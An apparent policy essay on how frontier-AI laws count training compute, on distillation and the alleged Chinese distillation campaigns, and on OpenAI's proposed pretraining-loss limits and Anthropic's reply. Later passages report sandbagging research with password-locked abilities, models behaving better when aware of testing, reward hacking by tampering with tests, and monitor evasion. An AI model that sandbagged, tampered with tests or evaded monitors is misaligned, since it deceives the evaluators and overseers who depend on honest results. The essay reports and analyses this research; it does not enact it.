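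California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act count less compute. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that New York took its definition of a frontier model almost word for word from California. The New York text, as given in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, counts the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but doesn't mention teacher models or synthetic data. The natural reading is the narrowest, which counts only the model's own training, although a regulator might argue that generating the training data is part of the training run.

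New York's original law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), counted a model as a frontier model if its developer had distilled it from a frontier model and spent more than $5 million on compute for the final training run. The amendments of March 2026 removed this clause without replacing it.

Governor Kathy Hochul had criticized the whole bill for imposing broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments brought the bill into line with California's law. They also dropped a less noticed provision of the original law, which required large developers to describe how they would test whether someone could use their model to create another frontier model in a way that raised the risk of critical harm.

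### How much capability passes to the student

DistilBERT, an early and much-cited distilled model from 2019, kept 97% of the capability of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters, according to the Epoch AI article. Training it took 3% as much compute as training BERT, but that figure excludes the compute used to train BERT itself. BERT was also a small model that classified text and answered simple questions about it, so the result is weak evidence about models distilled from modern ones.

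Better evidence comes from DeepSeek, which in 2025 trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on answers from its own R1 model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores on AIME and MATH, two sets of competition math problems, and on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
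| 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student kept between 87% and 97% of its teacher's scores. It does nearly as much arithmetic per token as R1 but needs only about a twentieth of the memory, because R1 has 671 billion parameters in total. The smallest student still did well on MATH, but on GPQA it scored close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. A regulator who tested it only on MATH would have thought it far closer to its teacher than it was.

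Distillation of this kind takes very little compute. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on that many tokens takes about 8 × 10^20 operations, and generating them with R1 takes about 3 × 10^20. Together these are roughly a ten-thousandth of the EU threshold. The EU guidelines also count the training of the existing model that the student starts from, but the step that gives the student most of its new reasoning ability adds very little to the total.

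Across a wider range of abilities, the savings are smaller and harder to measure. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound. OpenAI's smaller "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. In head-to-head comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed severalfold for broadly similar capabilities, and by much more for a narrow skill. It would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities.

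### The dispute over Chinese models

In September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, alleged that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models over millions of requests since at least late 2024. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and describes distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The companies allegedly hid their identity behind resellers and a grey market of proxy services. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, reports that the advisory also mentions fraudulent accounts.

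The advisory also calls DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. However, the advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, even though GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out later. DeepSeek had released the first versions of V3 and R1 by January 2025, so the two models could at most have helped train later versions.

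China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use worldwide, including in the United States. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article for the state-run Global Times, that the ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. According to AsiaOne, Chinese officials had said in private talks in July that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but they made no firm commitments.

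The evidence about particular models is also disputed. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that researchers saw no evidence for claims that Moonshot had distilled its Kimi K3 model, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. The advisory later asserted that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Fable 5 had been generally available for only about six weeks when Shen's article appeared, so its answers probably shaped only the last stages of K3's training.

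A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor among others such as engineering, algorithms and data. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) takes the second view, arguing that Chinese progress would not slow greatly without outputs from frontier models, though it accepts that these outputs give a student model a very efficient start in reasoning.

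Epoch AI's estimates support the second view, though they still give distillation an important role. Many Chinese companies have about a tenth as much compute as the leading American ones. If distillation cuts the compute they need by a factor of three, they still have to make up the remaining factor of more than three in other ways or accept being behind. Reasoning well across many kinds of task also usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning, which a company has to do for itself. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) still single out distillation among the ways Chinese developers benefit from American technology, because its effect may be large and it is relatively easy to fix.

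There is no sign that the six companies distilled American models to stay below a compute threshold. A shortage of advanced chips was reason enough. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was getting repeated use out of one expensive query. Distillation is a form of substitution under the export controls, because they restrict chips but do not count answers bought from a model running on chips elsewhere. Avoidance is lawful by definition, so distillation is only partly avoidance. It is legal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms, and opening accounts by fraud would go further than breaking those terms.

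Even under the EU's method of counting, these campaigns would add little to a model's compute total. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have obtained as many as 100 billion tokens from Claude. If Claude had 500 billion active parameters, generating those tokens would have taken 10^23 operations, or 1% of the EU threshold. MiniMax would have to guess that figure, because customers don't know how large Claude is.

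### Whether a student is less dangerous

In the accounting example, training the student took 0.6% of the compute used to train the teacher, but that doesn't mean the student carries 0.6% of the risk. The teacher also still exists after distillation, so the student's risk usually adds to the teacher's.

A weaker model may be much safer for harms that require rare expertise. Someone trying to make a biological weapon needs obscure knowledge, which small students tend to lose, and running more copies of a model that gives wrong answers doesn't help. The reduction in risk may be smaller for harms that depend on volume, such as fraud or routine hacking, because a student takes less computation to run. The example student needs 8 × 10^10 operations per token and its teacher needs 10^12, so the chips that run one copy of the teacher could run about 12 copies of the student.

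Students are also easier to steal and harder to supervise. Stored at one byte per parameter, the 40-billion-parameter model takes up 40 gigabytes, which fits on a single data-centre chip and can be copied in less than an hour over a connection of 100 megabits per second. If a user runs it on a private machine, the teacher's developer can't see the requests, whereas it could notice dangerous ones made through its own service and close the account. ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, in which researchers linked to the Chinese military used American models' outputs to train small, specialized models that can run locally. The papers and patents show intent and some technical success, but not that the military has used the models.

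Much distillation happens inside a single company. Meta, for example, trained its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models with the help of a larger one called Behemoth. The risk is probably lower in such cases, because a developer that has tested a teacher thoroughly already knows a good deal about what its students might do. But the American state laws do not require it to test the students. Under New York's law, a large developer could keep a teacher for internal use and sell only students trained with less than 10^26 operations. It would have to send the state regular summaries of the risks from using the teacher internally, but it would not have to publish a report on the models the public can use.

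### Counting teachers without regulating every small model

One remedy is to add the teacher's training to every student's total, but this would also regulate many harmless models. A chatbot with 1 billion parameters, small enough for a phone, would count as a frontier model if it had learned from one. The law firm BurgherGray, in *New Yorks Raise Act* (2026), warned of a "knowledge distillation trap" in New York's original law. The firm also doubted that the state could enforce the law against Chinese developers with no presence in the United States, which would leave domestic companies with most of the burden.

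The objection is strong against the simple remedy, but New York's original clause was much narrower. It covered a student model only if its capabilities were similar or equivalent to its teacher's and its compute cost more than $5 million. The law also imposed duties only on developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. A start-up with one distilled model would have had no duties, so the clause would mainly have covered smaller models from the largest companies.

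If anything, the clause covered too little. At the price and efficiency that DeepSeek reported for V3, $5 million buys about 3.5 × 10^24 operations. The example student would have cost about $1.7 million, so it would have been exempt. Training the 32-billion-parameter student on R1's answers would have cost little more than $1,000. Because distillation makes capable models cheap to train, any spending limit high enough to exempt harmless students will also exempt some very capable ones.

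It would be better to use the teacher's training compute to decide which students need testing. A general-purpose student of a frontier model could take a short, standard set of tests for dangerous capabilities, and its developer would have further duties only if the results were worrying. A 1.5-billion-parameter student with near-random scores in science would probably be cleared quickly. Testing would cost more than counting operations. Developers would also have to disclose their teachers, and those who broke a rival's terms by distilling its model would be reluctant to do so.

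Regulators could also place duties on the teacher's developer, which is already above the threshold and can see who is buying unusual amounts of output. The American agencies recommend that developers watch for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, share information about suspicious customers, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Altering answers could harm customers whom the developer has wrongly suspected.

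None of this works well when the teacher's parameters are public, because anyone can run it privately. Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today* that the best open models are now strong enough to serve as teachers, which makes it harder to tell where a student's abilities came from. Casper and colleagues would leave open teachers out of the count, partly because nobody can reliably trace the compute behind them. A regulator's best chance to limit what students inherit from an open teacher is before its developer publishes the parameters.

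## A proposed limit on pretraining loss and the gains it does not count

Training compute measures what goes into a model, so a developer with efficient algorithms or a strong teacher model can get more capability than its compute total suggests. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers instead track pretraining loss, which is a result of training. He wants the leading developers to agree not to push it below certain values until they can understand and monitor their models better.

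### How well a model predicts text

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next token in a very large amount of text, a stage called pretraining. In post-training, the developer uses reinforcement learning and other methods to teach the model to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Pretraining loss measures only the results of the first stage. To calculate it, the developer runs the model on text that was not in its training data and records the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln(p).

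Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so lowering the loss from 1.80 to 1.75 lowers perplexity from 6.05 to 5.75. A perplexity of 6 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

Pretraining loss should track capability better than compute does, because it already reflects improvements in algorithms. If better algorithms let a developer reach the same loss using compute below a regulatory threshold, a limit on loss would still cover the model.

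OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own source code. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that solved open problems in mathematics. From GPT-3.5 to the recent model, the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from about 37% to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability would be about 50%, but does not know what they will be.

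OpenAI may reach that range soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. In November, OpenAI had an unreleased model with a loss of 0.732. At the recent rate, the company would get from there to 0.70 in about two and a half months, compared with nearly a year and a half at the earlier rate.

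The acceleration is less certain than these figures make it look. The recent rate is four to ten times the earlier one, depending on how METR fits the trend. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

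### Pachocki's common limits

A lower loss means a better model, so the limit would be a minimum, and a developer would comply by keeping its model's loss above it. The limit would hold until developers reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a second program reads the reasoning a model writes out before it answers and looks for signs of misconduct. Developers would then agree on the next limit.

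Pachocki favors using loss because benchmarks quickly go out of date as models reach the top scores, while loss has remained the same yardstick for years. A developer can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins. He considers the matter urgent because of progress in mathematics. Soon after OpenAI's researchers switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, they were posting solutions to long-open problems one after another. Pachocki thinks similar progress could come in AI research itself as early as 2027, and doubts that alignment and monitoring would keep up.

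The proposal is still an outline. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that it does not specify where the first limit should be or when it should apply. According to Cornelißen, Pachocki also acknowledges four weaknesses. Each company measures loss on its own data. A loss figure does not show what a model can do. Teaching a model to reason before answering makes it far more capable without lowering its loss. Nobody knows how low loss can go, so near the minimum a tiny fall could mean a large gain in capability.

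The first weakness is probably the easiest to fix. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and each model's values of −ln(p) add up to 120. The loss is 0.80 for a model that splits the passage into 150 tokens and 0.60 for one that splits it into 200. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the difference, and several people at OpenAI replied that this adjustment would not be hard. Companies would also need a shared test text, which a third party could prepare.

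### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan, who had led the 2020 research showing that loss falls predictably as compute grows, welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curve. The Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心 gives the fullest account of the figures in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude model in March 2023 to 0.279 for three models released between June 2024 and February 2025. It reached 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest released model, and 0.225 for an internal model in November 2026. These values come from Anthropic's own test data, so they are not directly comparable with OpenAI's.

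Kaplan grants that loss is an excellent research tool and can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He also thinks it reflects capability much better than training compute does, now that most progress comes from better algorithms. McCandlish's disclosure concerned the Claude models of 2026, but Kaplan believes a developer might stay at the frontier in future too without exceeding 10^26 operations in any single run. Still, he sees three drawbacks to using loss as a limit.

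First, pretraining loss does not measure gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
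| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A model with very low loss is almost certainly capable, but one with a higher loss may be capable too, so a safety rule that limits loss has a serious fault, because it can allow capable models.

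The second drawback is that a developer can make its loss look worse with little sacrifice. It could change the final stage of training, add other objectives to next-token prediction, or let the format of the test text differ from that of the training text. These changes need not weaken the finished product, and customers do not pay for low loss. Larsen and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

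A less extreme trick would be enough to get round a limit. If a developer trained a model to put 3% of its probability on a meaningless token at every step, the probability of each real token would fall by 3% and the loss would rise by −ln(0.97), or about 0.03. That is about the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra, at 0.761, and OpenAI's stronger internal model. The developer's software could ignore the extra token in everyday use.

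An auditor who could read the training code would easily catch this one. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, expect auditors to notice most flagrant cases. They are less sure about honest changes that happen to raise the measured loss, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that it must be easy to raise perplexity while barely affecting useful abilities. Davidmanheim answered that most other plausible measures are easier to game, but agreed that a limit on pretraining alone is not enough.

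Kaplan's third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

### More reinforcement learning on the same base model

A developer at the loss limit could leave its pretrained model unchanged and spend the freed compute and staff time on post-training. It might pretrain a smaller, cheaper model and then apply very heavy reinforcement learning. It could also move some ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement-learning stage, where a rule about pretraining might not apply. These are all forms of substitution, like the banks' use of conduits.

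Past models show that this substitution can be large. OpenAI's models gained 22 points on the index between GPT-4o and o3, while their pretraining loss fell by only 0.002. From the whole curve, Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and developers turned to reinforcement learning. The timing suggests that these changes may have caused the faster growth, though other things also changed in those years.

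These gains came when developers had done little reinforcement learning, so they do not show how much it can improve a fixed base model. Ord estimated in 2025, from OpenAI's published charts, that a developer needs about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the improvement from using 100 times as much computation when running the model. If that still holds, the substitution comes to require a great deal of computation. Larsen and colleagues are also unsure how much further post-training can go without better base models, but they find it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing base models into an AI researcher better than any human, which is close to what Pachocki fears.

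Kaplan also argues that models built this way would be less safe. According to 机器之心, Anthropic ran automated alignment audits on four models post-trained in the same period. Lower audit scores mean less misaligned behaviour.

| Model, from weakest to strongest base | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

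Kaplan says this is because a stronger base model generalizes better from its alignment training. Reinforcement learning, however, can magnify any mistake in how the developer scores the model's answers. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, each a set of tasks with its own scoring. If an environment rewards a program for passing a test, for example, the model may learn to tamper with the test. Kaplan links some recently reported incidents to faulty environments.

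The evidence is limited, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. The audits compare four base models after similar post-training, whereas a loss limit would lead developers to give the same base model much more reinforcement learning. Nobody has published a comparison of the same base model with and without that extra training. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so its score may be low partly because it behaved better under observation.

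Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves chain-of-thought monitors less to read. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become somewhat harder to follow. Kaplan accepts this risk but replies that the models used as monitors will improve along with the models they watch. He thinks limiting pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unrestricted is more dangerous. His concern is reasonable, but it rests more on Anthropic's experience of training models than on published measurements.

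### Progress that builds up behind a limit

Larsen and colleagues support a limit on loss, though they prefer other ways of slowing AI development. Their main worry, which is not among Kaplan's three drawbacks, is that companies would still have an incentive to discover better algorithms, and the unused discoveries would pile up. If developers later relaxed the limit, or one of them broke it, capability could quickly jump most of the way back to its old trend. A thief who stole the algorithms and had never agreed to the limit could make the same jump.

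This resembles a bank that shrinks in December and expands again in January, except that the AI developer would come back bigger than before. Larsen and colleagues still think the delay is worthwhile, because the world could use the extra time to prepare and developers might lift the limits only gradually. They would also restrict pretraining research. Stein-Perlman would rather cap the compute companies use for AI research, or make them wait before using new models.

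### Computation at the time of use

In 2026 the loss of OpenAI's models fell much faster than before, but their capability scores did not rise correspondingly faster. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarizes a possible explanation from a research note that three METR researchers published on 5 December. Models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in loss at some times and mainly in their use of additional tokens at others. METR describes such notes as unfinished work, so this is only a hypothesis.

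Producing more output takes more inference compute, meaning the operations a model performs when somebody uses it. A user can spend them on a longer chain of reasoning or on repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of success on each attempt, at least one of 50 independent attempts will succeed 92% of the time. The user also needs a reliable way to tell which attempt succeeded. Mathematics has programs that check proofs, and a hacker can easily tell whether a break-in worked, but many other tasks have no such test. At the same 5% success rate, if a checker accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones, the first answer it accepts will be right only about half the time, however many attempts the user makes.

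Attempts are not fully independent either. Suppose a model has a 10% chance on half of its tasks and no chance on the rest, perhaps because it lacks some essential fact. Its average is still 5%, but after 50 attempts it solves about 50% of the tasks, instead of the 92% expected if it had a 5% chance on every task. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) found a similar pattern. An open model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software faults with one attempt at each, and 56% with 250. If every fault had been equally hard, 25 attempts would have fixed nearly all of them. Without an automatic checker, methods for picking the best answer stopped improving after a few hundred attempts.

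Extra inference can therefore make a weaker model as good as a stronger one at some tasks, but it cannot supply knowledge the model lacks. The danger is greatest where success is easy to recognize, as it is in much of hacking. Making a biological weapon this way is harder, because each attempt may take weeks in a laboratory.

Training-compute thresholds and loss limits both miss the capability a model gains from inference. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that many governments were writing laws on the assumption that larger pretraining runs would produce more advanced AI, just as companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use. Ord concluded in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that rapid growth in inference by users would derail regulation based on training compute. One model can then have many levels of capability, depending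 on how much each user is willing to spend.

Adding inference to a model's compute total would not help much, because the total would then mostly measure how popular the model was. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters writes 20,000 tokens per attempt. At two operations per parameter per token, 50 attempts take 2 × 10^17 operations. That is one five-hundred-millionth of the 10^26 threshold, so a single dangerous use would hardly change the total. But if a billion people each asked for 50 attempts at a homework problem, they would add 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the threshold.

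Ord was less definite about companies that use inference during training. A developer can let a model reason for a long time, train it to give the resulting answers directly, and then repeat the process with the improved model. A limit on pretraining loss might miss all of this work, while compute thresholds may cover part of it because some count reinforcement learning or synthetic data.

### Testing for capability directly

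Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measurements of the finished model. One is a general score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Another is a test of whether the model can evade the systems that monitor it, and a third is an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how involved humans still are. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results, including those for unreleased models. Developers would also wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research.

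Tests of a finished model capture improvements from any source, including algorithms, distillation and reinforcement learning. They can also capture gains from inference compute if the testers allow enough of it. Kaplan argues that a developer that wants a lower score on a broad index has to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and auditors are more likely to detect a lie than a strange choice in pretraining.

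The argument is weaker for tests of a single dangerous skill, because most customers would never miss that skill. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), Teun van der Weij and colleagues prompted leading models to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects while keeping their general performance. They also trained models to hide a particular ability unless the user entered a password. A developer could use either method, and a model that detects it is being tested might underperform without being told to. Evaluators therefore need enough access to train the model further and see whether the missing ability returns.

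Even honest tests can set the level too low. A tester who gives the model one attempt at each task will record a 5% success rate where an attacker who makes many attempts and has a good way to check them could reach 92%. Anthropic tested Claude models in the best internal set-up but OpenAI's models in the publicly available one, so Kaplan's comparison between the companies is uneven. Testers could measure performance at several levels of spending and see how quickly it rises, but they would still have to guess how much an attacker would spend.

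Capability scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If the law applied to models scoring 155 or higher, nobody could say with confidence whether it covered that model. The interval is about as wide as the 6.9-point gap that Anthropic measured between Claude Fable 5.2 and the company's much stronger internal model from November.

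Tests also cover only the dangers somebody has thought of, which is where Pachocki's case for using loss is strongest. If a new base model brings an ability that no benchmark measures, a sharp fall in loss may be the only warning. A limit on tested capability also lets unused algorithms accumulate. Larsen and colleagues expect slightly more of them to accumulate than under a loss limit, because a capability limit holds back post-training as well.

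Still, a threshold on a dangerous ability has one advantage over a threshold on compute or loss. If a developer avoids it by leaving the relevant knowledge out of the training data, the model is less dangerous, at least until a user can teach the knowledge back. For a model with public parameters, that may take only a little fine-tuning, so evaluators would have to test both whether the model has the ability and how easily a user could restore it.
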